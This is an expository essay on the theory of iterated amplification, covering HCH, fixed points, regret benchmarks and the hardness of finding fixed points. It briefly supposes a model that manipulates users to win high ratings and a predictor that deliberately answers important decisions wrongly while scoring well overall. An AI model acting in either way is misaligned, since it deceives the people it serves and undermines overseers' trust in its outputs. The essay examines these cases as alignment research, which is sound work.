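# Guarantees relative to the fixed point of iterated amplification

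## How amplification and distillation work, and what repeating them means

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI model on tasks that people can neither do nor check by themselves. A human expert answers questions with the help of several copies of the model. The model then learns to give the same answers on its own, quickly and in one step, and the cycle repeats with copies of the improved model as helpers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* and tested it on small algorithmic puzzles, where the model learned almost as quickly as it did with ordinary training on the correct answers. Many writers call the method iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), after the two halves of the cycle.

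Researchers have little practical experience with iterated amplification. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists it among the techniques that researchers have proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. Much of the reasoning about it therefore concerns an idealised end state in which another cycle would change nothing. How much of that reasoning applies to a model trained in practice is a separate and harder question.

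### Where human supervision runs out

Training needs a signal that distinguishes better outputs from worse ones. For a game such as Go, a program can work out who won. A person can label photographs, and can at least judge how well a car was driven. Christiano and colleagues were interested in tasks where neither approach works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person does these tasks well or can take in enough of the situation to grade someone else's attempt. Waiting to see how things turn out can take too long, since each new data point for a public transit system takes about ten years to arrive.

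In practice, developers often resort to a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to correlate with what they want. User-reported satisfaction is a typical proxy for long-term benefit to society. A model that maximises it hard enough may learn to maintain false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Asking people to judge anyway has a similar weakness. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for tasks without clear success criteria on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One of its examples is deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about the safety of a later, more capable model. Training a model on human approval of such decisions will tend to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

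Some work is also too long for a person to check. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's Claude model. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, it runs to roughly 17 million lines of code, far more than anyone could read. The proof could still be checked because the code is in Lean, a language whose checker can verify each logical step, and the checker accepted it. There is no comparable checker for a transit plan.

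### One round, step by step

In the 2018 proposal, a human overseer, H, still provides the signal for training the model, X, but has help doing so.

The first half of each round is amplification. It begins with a question from a broad pool, such as which of two transit designs is better for a city. Before answering, H thinks of a subquestion that would help, such as what each design would cost, and puts it to a copy of X, which returns a subanswer. H reads the subanswer and asks another subquestion, such as which groups of users each design would serve badly or what might go wrong during construction. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H weighs the subanswers and writes a final answer.

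In distillation, the other half of the process, X trains by supervised learning on many pairs of questions and final answers to predict the answer from the question alone. The pairs leave out the subquestions, so X has to reach in one step a conclusion that took H several steps, and it may use a method quite unlike H's.

Each round decomposes a question only one level deep. The copy of X that estimates the cost does not use further copies, so any greater depth has to come from repeating the round. The pool of questions must include the subquestions as well as the questions that people care about, or X will never learn to give H useful help. Because human time is expensive, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to imitate H's part (choosing subquestions and combining subanswers) and used it to generate the training pairs.

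At the start, X answers at random, so H ignores it and answers whatever a person can answer unaided. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then give slightly better answers by using X for the simple parts of a question, and X can copy those in turn.

Ajeya Cotra's explainer *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* compares this with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network proposes moves, a compute-intensive search that calls the network many times finds better ones, and the network is trained to predict the search's result. The analogy is close, except that the rules of Go determine who won, while iterated amplification has no outside score. Its standard for a good answer is implicit in how H splits questions and puts the pieces together, so nothing external corrects an error in how H does this.

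The method assumes that H with several copies of X does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues point out that the signal is useful even if ten copies working together are only 10% better than one, and that efficiency hardly matters because distillation removes the extra computation. Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful, at least about research on AI safety. Decomposition helps only if people can judge each piece more reliably than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question whether they can, since some subquestions in this field will themselves require contested judgements. Combining the pieces is also difficult. Suppose ten subanswers each give evidence that a system is safe, but all ten depend on the same unnoticed assumption. If H treats them as independent, H will be overconfident even though no single subanswer was wrong.

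### The round as an operator

Both the model and the assisted human take in questions and give out answers, so the same kind of mathematical object can describe them. A policy is a rule that gives, for each question, a probability distribution over answers. The amplification operator T takes a policy X and returns the policy T(X), which describes how H answers when H can consult copies of X. Write X₀ for the untrained model and Xₙ for the model after round n. One round is then

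Xₙ₊₁ = Distill(T(Xₙ)).

H is the same person throughout, and only the helpers change.

A small example shows what repetition does. A permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 64 is a table that sends each number to a number in the same range, with no two sent to the same number. If σ sends 5 to 12 and 12 to 40, then applying σ twice to 5 gives 40, written σ²(5) = 40. The questions in this example all have the form "what is σᵏ(x)?", where k is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64.

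When k = 1, H looks up σ(x) in the table. For any larger k, H asks X to apply σ to x half that many times, then asks X to apply σ the same number of times to the answer. Assume for now that distillation is exact, so that the trained model reproduces the assisted human perfectly, and that X₀ guesses uniformly among the 64 numbers.

In round 1, H answers every k = 1 question from the table. For k = 2, H has to ask X₀ for σ(5) and gets a guess, so the final answer is a guess too. X₁ is therefore right only for k = 1. In round 2, H asks X₁ for σ(5) and gets 12, then asks for σ(12) and gets 40, and X₂ learns to answer 40 directly. In round 3, the same two-step procedure handles k = 4, because X₂ can now supply both halves. After round n, the model is right for every k up to 2ⁿ⁻¹. Since 64 is 2⁶, it first gets k = 64 right after round 7. In round 8, H asks the same questions, receives the same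 subanswers and gives the same final answers, so X₈ is identical to X₇.

This is a simplified version of a task in the 2018 paper, which uses the same halving. In the paper, k can be any whole number from 2 to 63, and an odd k takes one extra application of σ after the two halves. H gets σ(x) from a built-in lookup, so it can square and cube the permutation without help from X, and the questions have five levels of depth instead of the seven in the version above. H was a hand-written program, and training ran continuously without separate rounds.

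### Fixed points and HCH

A fixed point of amplification is a policy X* with T(X*) = X*, meaning that H, with copies of X* to consult, gives the same answers X* gives alone. In the permutation example, the only fixed point is the policy that answers every question correctly, because a policy that T leaves unchanged must agree with H's lookup at k = 1, must then be right at k = 2, and so on up to k = 64. Where questions can lead back to one another, amplification may have several fixed points.

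The idealised fixed point is a policy called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano, in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), imagined a person called Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can thus consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a further copy, without limit. This works when each Hugh answers what he can and passes on only smaller questions. If each passed his question on unchanged, the chain would never produce an answer. For σ⁶⁴(x), the person at the top consults two people about k = 32, each of whom consults two about k = 16, and so on down to 64 people who each look up a single entry in the table. HCH therefore uses 127 people to produce an answer that X₇ gives in a single step.

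Christiano called HCH the best way he then had to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he granted that it had plenty of problems. The fixed point matters in large part because it offers a standard that depends on the human, and on how the human chooses to reason, but that may still lie far beyond what the human could do alone. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, accordingly argues that whether the training target is good depends on whether HCH is. He also says that training would arrive at HCH given infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

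### How far a trained model is from the ideal

No real training run meets those conditions, so it helps to measure how far apart two policies are. For a single question, we can use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to the same set of answers. If one policy answers 12 with probability 0.9 and 7 with probability 0.1, and another answers 12 with probability 0.6 and 7 with probability 0.4, the distance on that question is 0.3. The distance between the policies is the largest of these distances over all questions.

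The permutation example shows how strict this measure is. After round 6, the model is right for six of the seven values of k. For k = 64 it still guesses, so the correct answer has a probability of 1/64, compared with 1 under X*. The model's distance from X* is therefore 63/64, the same as before training. One more round reduces it to zero. The number of correct answers would have risen steadily throughout. Both measures are valid, but a guarantee about the distance covers the worst question as well as the average one, which matters if a single bad answer could do serious harm.

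The same measure gives two further quantities. The one-round gap of a policy X is the distance between X and T(X), so a fixed point is a policy whose gap is zero. The gap can be measured without knowing X*, because it compares the model only with H assisted by that model. The distillation error ε is the distance between the model at the end of a round and the amplified system it was trained to copy. If H with the help of X₁ always answers that σ²(5) is 40, and X₂ gives 40 only 97% of the time, the error on that question is 0.03, so ε is at least 0.03. In the next round, H uses the slightly faulty X₂ as a helper.

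Some distillation error is to be expected. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, note that the model would eventually solve tasks of any difficulty in a single call if every round of training worked perfectly and people could always break a task into slightly easier ones. They argue that this won't happen. For example, a small neural network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one pass, even from correct examples. More generally, the full tree of subquestions can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and no model can be relied on to compress that tree into one step. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, has the same limitation and plays very strong but imperfect chess.

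With imperfect distillation, training settles, if at all, on a model that amplifying and then distilling leaves unchanged, and that model need not be a fixed point of T. Christiano drew this distinction early on. He defined a version of HCH for a given prediction algorithm, in which the algorithm predicts what a human would say after consulting that same version. He warned that this version is quite different from the algorithm's prediction of the true HCH.

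A reader of Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post on what such proposals could compute in theory, argued that the exact fixed point, where further rounds change nothing, could solve problems too hard for any physical machine, so nobody will ever build it. The reader concluded that the existing safety arguments, which are about the fixed point, do not establish that any model people can build is safe. Another reader replied that it is still useful to know what happens at the optimum, just as one has more trust in a reinforcement learning algorithm that provably finds the best policy given unlimited data and computing power. That seems a good reason to study the limit, but it doesn't answer the first reader's objection. Answering it would take a statement about how the trained model itself, with its errors and finite number of rounds, relates to the fixed point.

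## Three things a trained model could be required to match

A guarantee about a trained model X has to name something for X to match, and iterated amplification offers three candidates. X could match a fixed mentor M, such as the human H working without help. It could match T(X), which is H with copies of X to consult. Or it could match X*, the policy that amplification leaves unchanged. If matching means giving nearly the same answers, and d(X, Y) is the distance between two policies, the requirements are

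- mentor benchmark: d(X, M) ≤ δ
- one-round benchmark: d(X, T(X)) ≤ δ
- fixed-point benchmark: d(X, X*) ≤ δ

for some small δ.

In the permutation example, these three differ widely. After round 3, the model is right for k = 1, 2 and 4. H without a helper is right only for k = 1, so the model already outperforms that mentor. H with copies of X₃ also gets k = 8 right, and X* gets all seven values right. After one more round, the model matches T(X₃), but H can then consult X₄ and gets k = 16 right as well. M and X* stay fixed during training, but T(X) changes whenever X does, so a guarantee relative to T(X) over many rounds needs a notion of regret with a changing benchmark (dynamic regret).

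Distillation was exact in that example, but the one-round gap stayed at 63/64 until round 7. A low training loss shows that the new model resembles the amplified version of the old model, but not that it resembles its own amplified version.

### Close answers and equal scores

Matching can also mean scoring as well as the benchmark, which is a weaker requirement. If every answer earns a score between 0 and 1, the expected scores of two policies differ by at most the distance between them. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) uses this standard fact to turn guarantees about prediction into guarantees about planning. The two policies from the previous section answer 12 with probability 0.9 and 0.6, and otherwise answer 7, so the distance between them is 0.3. If only 12 earns a point, their expected scores differ by 0.3, the most the bound allows. If 7 also earns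 half a point, their expected scores are 0.95 and 0.80, a difference of 0.15.

Suwandi gives a simple counterexample to the converse. There are two equally likely environments and two actions. Action 0 scores 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and action 1 does the reverse, so each scores 1/2 on average. A planner with a perfect model of the odds faces a tie, which it breaks in favour of action 0. A planner whose model overrates action 1 by any amount picks action 1. The two planners have equal expected scores, but the distance between them is 1, because in the first environment one scores 1 and the other scores 0.

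If two policies get equal scores under every way of scoring, their answers must be close. One way of scoring gives 1 to every answer in the set whose total probability differs most between the policies, and 0 to all other answers. The difference between the policies' average scores is then the full distance between them.

Training by imitation provides something similar on average. The usual loss is higher the less probability a model gave to H's answer. A model's average distance from the target is at most the square root of about 0.35 times its excess loss in bits over a perfect imitator, an inequality that Suwandi also uses. An average excess of 0.02 bits therefore keeps the average distance below 0.09. But a question that makes up a thousandth of the training set could have an excess of 20 bits with that average excess, and the inequality gives no useful limit for that question. Suwandi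 proves the corresponding limit for rare histories of interaction and shows that it cannot be improved in general.

### Regret against a fixed mentor

Much of the existing theory uses the mentor benchmark and compares scores. Regret here is the mentor's total score minus the learner's. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps (sublinear regret), the average shortfall per step goes to zero.

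*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a recent example. Its agent considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and normally takes the action with the highest expected reward. It has one or more trusted mentors, human or AI. At step t, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a while with probability t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. A mentor also takes over whenever the agent's forecast of future reward falls below a threshold. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. Once the agent has seen steady good rewards, it therefore has little to gain and possibly a lot to lose by trying something new.

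Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps at which this agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps. When T is a million, T^(2/3) is 10,000, or 1% of the steps, but the bound also contains constants that may be very large.

Ebtekar and Cohen compare the agent at each step with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current situation. An agent that had ruined its prospects early on could do well by this measure, because a mentor could achieve little from that situation either. They address this problem with a separate safety theorem. If L is large enough, the reward-maximising part of the agent never brings about an event with a short description until a mentor has done so.

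*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) instead compares an agent and a mentor that start in the same state and each face the consequences of their own actions. The agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations, and both its regret and its number of requests grow sublinearly. The proof assumes that what the mentor does in one state is a good guide to what to do in similar states.

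Sublinear regret still permits a good deal of harm. An agent that caused √T disasters in T steps, such as 1,000 in a million, would have sublinear regret if the loss from each disaster were bounded. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore require that the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approach the mentor's as T grows. They show that no algorithm can achieve this in general while asking for help at a vanishing rate, but that it is possible when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic.

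X* is a fixed policy too, but HCH can't be the mentor because all of these algorithms need a mentor who can demonstrate what to do, and nobody can ask HCH for a demonstration. The strongest adviser available during training is H with the current model. Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that their safety mechanism blocks good novelties along with bad ones, including outcomes that require superhuman performance the mentors can't achieve. Amplification is largely meant to reach such outcomes.

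Their agent is also not computable. Suwandi examined how the handover rule changes over a finite number of steps when a learned predictor replaces the ideal one. The two versions are guaranteed to agree on whether to hand over only if the forecast is further from the threshold than a margin of roughly L + 1 times a bound on the distance between their predictions. With L = 99 and a bound of 0.01, the margin is 1, as large as the whole range of true rewards. Since the safety theorem needs a large L, an approximate version would need a very accurate predictor. Agreement about handovers also doesn't guarantee similar performance. In Suwandi's two-environment case, neither planner would hand over, but in the first environment one always succeeds and the other always fails.

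### A benchmark built from the model itself

In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano gave a different reason for not stopping at a human benchmark. He considered a program, Predict, and a comparison class C, such as every prediction strategy that a living human could carry out. The guarantee is that on any sequence of data, Predict does almost as well in total as the best single member of C. Christiano preferred this to guarantees that hold only when new data come from the same distribution as the training data, because that condition usually fails in real use.

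Such a guarantee is fairly easy to achieve for prediction. Once the next data point arrives, the learner can score every strategy in C, including unused ones, so the regret need only grow with the logarithm of the size of C. In reinforcement learning, the learner may have to try a strategy to find out how good it is, so the regret is generally proportional to the size of C.

A total score does not show where the errors fall. Suppose that, of 1,000 questions, 990 concern trivial details that look random to people and 10 are important decisions. A person gets half the trivia and all the decisions right, for a score of 505. A predictor that gets all the trivia right and every decision wrong scores 990. It is far better than human-level by this measure, but useless for the purpose. Christiano imagined a predictor that does this deliberately, gaining a point for each trivial detail it predicts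 well and giving one up to answer completely wrongly whenever a decision matters. He thought this would be very unnatural behaviour, but a guarantee relative to humans does not exclude it.

A person working with the predictor could score 1,000 by using its answers on the trivia and ordinary human judgement on the decisions. Christiano's remedy was to compare Predict with a class C[Predict] of elaborations on Predict. The class might contain every strategy humans could carry out while consulting Predict, or every linear predictor that uses Predict's outputs as an extra input. He called this unsatisfying, "to say the least". The bad predictor's regret against the team is only 10, or 1% of the questions, so the comparison rules out this predictor only if the allowed regret is smaller than the number of important decisions, or if the score gives those decisions more weight.

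The class C[X] contains T(X), because one thing a human can do with X is consult copies of it. The class also contains H ignoring X, so a model that matches the class also matches the unaided human. If X comes within δ of T(X)'s expected score on every question under every way of scoring, then the one-round gap, which is the distance between X and T(X), is at most δ, and X is nearly a fixed point.

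Hazan and Kale, in *Computational Equivalence of Fixed Points and No Regret Algorithms*, proved a version of this for repeated decisions. In each round t a learner chooses a point xₜ and then receives a payoff fₜ(xₜ). Let Φ be a set of modifications, each of which turns any decision into another. The regret relative to Φ is

max over φ in Φ of Σₜ fₜ(φ(xₜ)) − Σₜ fₜ(xₜ).

If each φ in Φ maps all decisions to a single point, Φ-regret is ordinary regret against a fixed alternative. If Φ contains the amplification operator, Φ-regret compares the learner with its own amplified version.

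Suppose an algorithm keeps this regret sublinear whatever the payoffs are. Whenever xₜ and φ(xₜ) are more than δ apart, an adversary can choose a payoff that gives xₜ nothing and gives φ(xₜ) the distance between them. If that happened in all of the first N rounds, the regret would exceed δN, which sublinear growth rules out once N is large. An algorithm whose regret never exceeds √N must therefore find an approximate fixed point, one that φ moves by at most 0.1, within the first 100 rounds. Hazan and Kale also proved the converse, that an efficient method for approximating fixed points yields an efficient algorithm with sublinear regret. The requirement is demanding because computer scientists know of no efficient way to find fixed points of arbitrary continuous maps.

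The argument has a gap if the learner may randomise over its decisions. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games*, showed that the learner then needs only a distribution over points whose average barely changes when the modification φ is applied to each point. Such a distribution is easy to produce by applying φ repeatedly for about 1/δ steps and picking one of the resulting points at random, as *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (2025) describes. Suppose H consults the model on a yes-or-no question and always gives the opposite answer. Exact training would alternate between "yes" and "no" forever, and every saved model would have a one-round gap of 1. But a model chosen at random from an even number of consecutive saved models would say "yes" half the time,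 both before and after amplification.

For some small classes, one can measure the shortfall directly. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) defines the "post-processing gap" as how much the best smooth adjustment of a predictor's outputs would reduce its loss. For example, a weather forecaster who always says 70% where it rains on half the days has an average squared error of 0.29, and could reduce it to 0.25 by saying 50%. The gap is small if and only if the predictor is close to calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a paper on language models, extends this link to predictions with many possible outcomes. But a forecaster who always says 50% in that climate has a gap of zero even though the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones, because adjusting a constant forecast only gives another constant, and 50% is the best one.

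### The human who only passes questions on

The one-round benchmark has the same weakness. Suppose H forwards every question unchanged to a copy of X and repeats the answer. Then T(X) = X for every X, so every policy is a fixed point. An untrained model that guesses at random has a one-round gap of zero, and so does a model that always gives the worst possible answer, so a gap of zero alone does not guarantee good answers.

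The problem also arises when H is less lazy. Suppose H works out the correct answer 1% of the time and forwards the question the other 99%. The only fixed point is then the policy that is always correct. A model that is always wrong has a one-round gap of 0.01, because H repeats the model's wrong answer 99% of the time, but its distance from X* is 1. A model can therefore match T(X) to within 1% and still be as far as possible from the fixed point, even though the fixed point is unique and ideal.

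A small gap between X and T(X) is stronger evidence that X is close to X* when H contributes more. If H solved half the questions independently and forwarded the rest, a gap of 0.01 would mean a distance of 0.02 from X*. Inferring the distance to X* from the gap therefore requires an additional fact about T, such as that amplification shrinks distances by a known factor.

### The fixed point of real training

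If real training converges, it converges to a policy X′ with X′ = Distill(T(X′)), which may differ from X*. The one-round gap of X′ is the distillation error that remains after convergence.

Even a small error of this kind can leave X′ far from X*. Take the permutation example again, and suppose that distillation is perfect except that the model leaves a random 1% of its answers blank. If H gets a blank from either call to the model, H leaves the final answer blank too. The model is then right 99% of the time for k = 1. For k = 2, H needs two correct subanswers, and distillation adds another 1% chance of a blank, so the model is right with probability 0.99³, or 97%. The loop settles after seven rounds on these values:

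| k | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers correct | 99% | 97% | 93% | 86% | 73% | 53% | 28% |

For k = 64 the probability is 0.99¹²⁷, one factor for each of the 127 people in the corresponding HCH tree. The settled model differs from its amplified version by at most 0.01, but its distance from X* is 0.72.

Training can also settle while the one-round gap is still large. If the network can only learn correct answers up to k = 16, H with its help will get k = 32 right in every round, and distillation will lose that improvement each time. The model stops changing between rounds, which would suggest that training was complete, but comparing it with T(X) would show that H with its help can still do better than the model alone.

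## Regret when the benchmark changes with the learner

A policy that matches its own amplified version is a fixed point, but during training the amplified version changes whenever the model does. Ordinary regret is a poor fit for this, because it compares the learner with an alternative that stays the same throughout. Online learning theory has a second definition for a benchmark that changes. In round n the learner makes a choice xₙ and incurs a loss lₙ(xₙ), so lower is better. Over N rounds,

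- static regret = Σₙ lₙ(xₙ) − minₓ Σₙ lₙ(x)
- dynamic regret = Σₙ lₙ(xₙ) − Σₙ minₓ lₙ(x)

The benchmark for static regret is the best single choice for all N rounds, while the benchmark for dynamic regret is the best choice in each round.

Suppose a model has to predict how often the assisted human H will say "yes" to a question, and its loss is the squared error. In round 1, H says "yes" 20% of the time. In round 2 the helpers have changed, and H says "yes" 80% of the time. A model that predicts 50% in both rounds has a loss of 0.3² = 0.09 each time, or 0.18 in total. No single prediction does better over the two rounds, so its static regret is zero. Predicting 20% and then 80% would have given zero loss, so its dynamic regret is 0.18. Dynamic regret is never smaller than static regret, because the benchmark for dynamic regret can also use the same prediction in every round.

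With convex losses, simple algorithms keep static regret sublinear for any sequence of losses. No algorithm can do this for dynamic regret against an unrestricted opponent. An opponent who sees each prediction first can set the true rate to 0% if the prediction is above 50% and to 100% otherwise, so the learner's loss is at least 0.25 per round. Most papers therefore bound dynamic regret in terms of how far the best choice moves from round to round. *Online Learning with Continuous Variations* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) points out that such a bound is not very informative when the learner affects that movement. If an algorithm keeps returning the same policy, the best choice may not move at all, but if it jumps between very different policies, the movement may grow with every round.

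### Losses that depend on the learner's own choice

Cheng and colleagues model this situation as continuous online learning. A function f(x, y), unknown to the learner, gives the loss that choice y would incur when the learner plays x. If the learner plays xₙ in round n, the loss function for that round is lₙ(y) = f(xₙ, y). The opponent can therefore react to the learner, but only to its current choice, and must respond to the same choice the same way each time. The slope of the loss must also change continuously as x changes. The learner's feedback may be noisy or biased, but regret is always computed from the true f.

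The idea came from imitation learning, which *Continuous Online Learning and New Insights to Online Imitation Learning* (Lee, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) treats in more detail. One example is a program that learns to drive by copying an expert. The program drives, the expert says what they would have done in each situation it got into, and the program retrains. If the program drifts towards the verge, it gets into situations the expert never would, so its driving determines what it has to learn next. The expert's advice for any given situation stays the same here, whereas in amplification the advice changes too, because H gets help from the current model. The function f covers both cases because it can depend on x in any continuous way.

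Amplification is continuous if H consults the model X a fixed number of times and sees only sampled answers. For example, if H asks X the same question twice and answers "yes" only when X does both times, H answers "yes" with probability p², where p is the probability that X answers "yes". More complicated procedures give longer polynomials, which are also continuous. Continuity can fail if H sees the model's exact probabilities and changes the answer when one of them crosses a threshold.

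### Sublinear dynamic regret and fixed points

Let T(x) be the choice y that minimises f(x, y). The first theorem of Cheng and colleagues assumes that f(x, y) is convex and continuous in y and that the possible choices form a closed, bounded and convex set. Under these conditions, achieving sublinear dynamic regret is equivalent to finding a fixed point of T. The proof uses the quantity

f(x, x) − min over y of f(x, y),

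which is the dynamic regret from a single round in which the learner plays x. It is zero exactly when x is a fixed point. If the total grows sublinearly, the learner must at some point play something very close to a fixed point. In the other direction, a learner that has found a fixed point can play it in every later round without adding any regret.

To apply this to amplification, suppose that every question has a yes-or-no answer, and write a policy as a list of its probabilities of saying "yes". Let the loss be the squared distance to the amplified policy, f(X, Y) = ‖Y − T(X)‖², where T is now the amplification operator and the squared distance adds up the squared differences over all questions. If the learner can represent T(X), the best possible loss in each round is zero, and

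dynamic regret = Σₙ ‖Xₙ − T(Xₙ)‖².

Dynamic regret is then the sum of the squared one-round gaps. The distance used here is at least as large as the difference on any single question, so if it is small, the worst-question gap used so far is also small.

Suppose this sum never exceeds √N. After 10,000 rounds it is at most 100, so the squared gaps average at most 0.01. At least one of the saved models then has a gap of 0.1 or less, and at most about 11% of them have a gap above 0.3. The developers could find one with a small gap by comparing each saved model with H assisted by that model, although this would take a lot of H's time. A model with a small gap can still be far from X*, as in the example of the human who forwards 99% of the questions.

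The result is weaker if the learner cannot represent T(X), because the benchmark in each round is then the best approximation it can represent. The network that can learn the permutation task only up to k = 16 has zero dynamic regret per round once it has settled, even though H with its help still does better than the network alone. For such a learner, sublinear dynamic regret leads to the fixed point of real training instead of X*. The theorem also assumes a convex set of choices, and the policies that a neural network of a given size can compute generally do not form one.

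### How hard the problem is in general

Cheng and colleagues also show that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Let d be the number of dimensions, which in the yes-or-no case is the number of questions. An algorithm that achieved sublinear dynamic regret for every such f, with a bound polynomial in d, would solve every problem in the class PPAD in polynomial time.

PPAD consists of search problems that always have a solution, where checking a solution is easy but the proof that one exists gives no quick way to find it. For example, in a huge network of one-way streets where at most one street enters each junction and at most one leaves, a route that starts at a junction no street enters must end somewhere. Following the route leads to its end, but it may pass through exponentially many junctions. Finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous map and finding a Nash equilibrium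 of a game are among the hardest problems in PPAD. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for them or proved that none exists.

The bound must be polynomial in d, because otherwise the learner could meet it by trying every policy. Testing ten probabilities per question would mean trying 1,000 policies for three questions and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reported. The hypothesis is that certain problems, including the logic problem 3-SAT, take exponential time to solve. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the algorithm OpenAI described runs in subexponential time. This would not by itself affect the PPAD result, which concerns polynomial time, because subexponential time can still be far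 longer. One can rewrite any PPAD problem as 3-SAT, but this usually makes it larger. If the rewriting turned n unknowns into n³, an algorithm that takes 2^√m steps for m unknowns would take 2^(n^1.5) steps, which is more than trying all 2ⁿ possibilities.

A proof that P equals NP would remove the obstacle, because it would show that every solution that is easy to check is also easy to find. *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (Eurasia Review, December 2026) lists P versus NP as an open question.

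*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) makes the obstacle more precise. It studies models that change the data they will later learn from, as when a bank's credit model influences what applicants report. A model is stable if retraining on the resulting data leaves it unchanged. Let L be the largest factor by which retraining stretches the distance between two models. With squared distance as the loss, finding an approximately stable model is easy when L is well below 1, but PPAD-complete when L exceeds 1 by even a small amount that depends on the required accuracy.

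Their proof can naturally be read in terms of amplification. Take any map S whose fixed points are hard to find, and define T(X) = 0.99X + 0.01S(X). Then T has the same fixed points as S but stretches distances only a little. This T describes a human who forwards 99% of the questions to the model and does something complicated with the rest. To find an X that S moves by at most 0.1, the learner has to bring the gap for T down to 0.001.

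Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a lower bound that holds whether or not P equals NP, because it counts trials instead of computing time. A learner that can only pick a model, retrain and observe the result may need a number of trials exponential in d, even for a rough approximation and with L only slightly above 1. A learner in iterated amplification is in much the same position, since it learns T(X) by watching H work with X.

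These are worst-case results for arbitrary maps, and H's method of splitting questions may give T a helpful structure. In the permutation example, if the model leaves 10% of its answers for k = 1 blank, H's share of correct answers for k = 2 falls from 100% to 81%. Amplification almost doubles the distance, so L is well above 1. Training still reaches the fixed point in seven rounds, because each value of k depends only on the one below it.

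### When efficient algorithms exist

Cheng and colleagues give conditions based on two constants. The first, α, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The second, β, measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the learner's choice changes. If β is zero, the learner does not change its own loss function, as in ordinary training on fixed data.

If α is greater than β, the map T multiplies distances by at most β/α. Dynamic regret then stays below a constant, however many rounds are played, if the learner plays whatever would have been best in the previous round. With squared distance to T(X) as the loss, α is 2 and β is 2L, so the condition is that L is below 1. If L is 1/2 and the first gap is 1, the squared gaps are at most 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 4/3. For imitation learning, Lee and colleagues conclude that when α is greater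 than β, exactly one policy is the best imitator in the situations it brings about.

If α equals β, playing the previous round's best choice may cycle, but other polynomial-time algorithms achieve sublinear dynamic regret. For example, when the human H always contradicts the model, full updates alternate forever. A learner that moves only halfway towards H's answers goes from 0% "yes" to 50% in one step and stays there, because when the model answers by coin flip, H also says "yes" half the time.

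For β greater than α, Cheng and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that works in general, though some of these problems are still easy. For example, H might overreact, saying "yes" 20% of the time when the model says it 60% of the time, which is three times as far from 50% in the opposite direction. If the model fully adopts H's answer each round, the swings grow. But if it moves only a tenth of the way toward H's answer each round, it goes from 60% to 56%, then to 53.6%, and approaches 50%. Small steps work here because of the direction of H's reaction, a property called monotonicity that the ratio β/α does not capture.

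When α is greater than β, a form of gradient descent has expected dynamic regret of order √N plus the total bias in the feedback. Random errors average out, but a bias of the same size in every round adds a term proportional to N, so the guarantee is no longer sublinear. If H has a persistent blind spot, the true f already includes it, so the learner will converge on answers with that blind spot and still have little regret.

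The basic model also assumes that f never changes, but the pool of questions may well change over a long training run. Cheng and colleagues extend their analysis to losses that also drift for reasons unrelated to the learner. If α is greater than β and the total drift is sublinear, playing the previous round's best choice still gives sublinear dynamic regret.

### Christiano and Dai on tasks that are "not too hard"

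Paul Christiano's argument for online guarantees requires a weaker guarantee than sublinear dynamic regret. He made the argument in the comments on an FAQ about his research agenda, in an exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment. Their example was testing whether another model is robust, meaning that no input makes it behave badly.

Christiano argues that if amplification works as intended, H with copies of the model can succeed at a task that is "not too hard" as long as the model can do subtasks that are also not too hard. He also assumes that the model has a regret bound relative to some other model, M, that does those subtasks well on average. The existence of such an M is roughly how he defines "not too hard". So if the developers keep giving H the task and training the model on the resulting subtasks, the model will eventually do the subtasks well on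 average, and H with its help will succeed at the task on average. The task can change during training, provided that the same M does well on the subtasks throughout.

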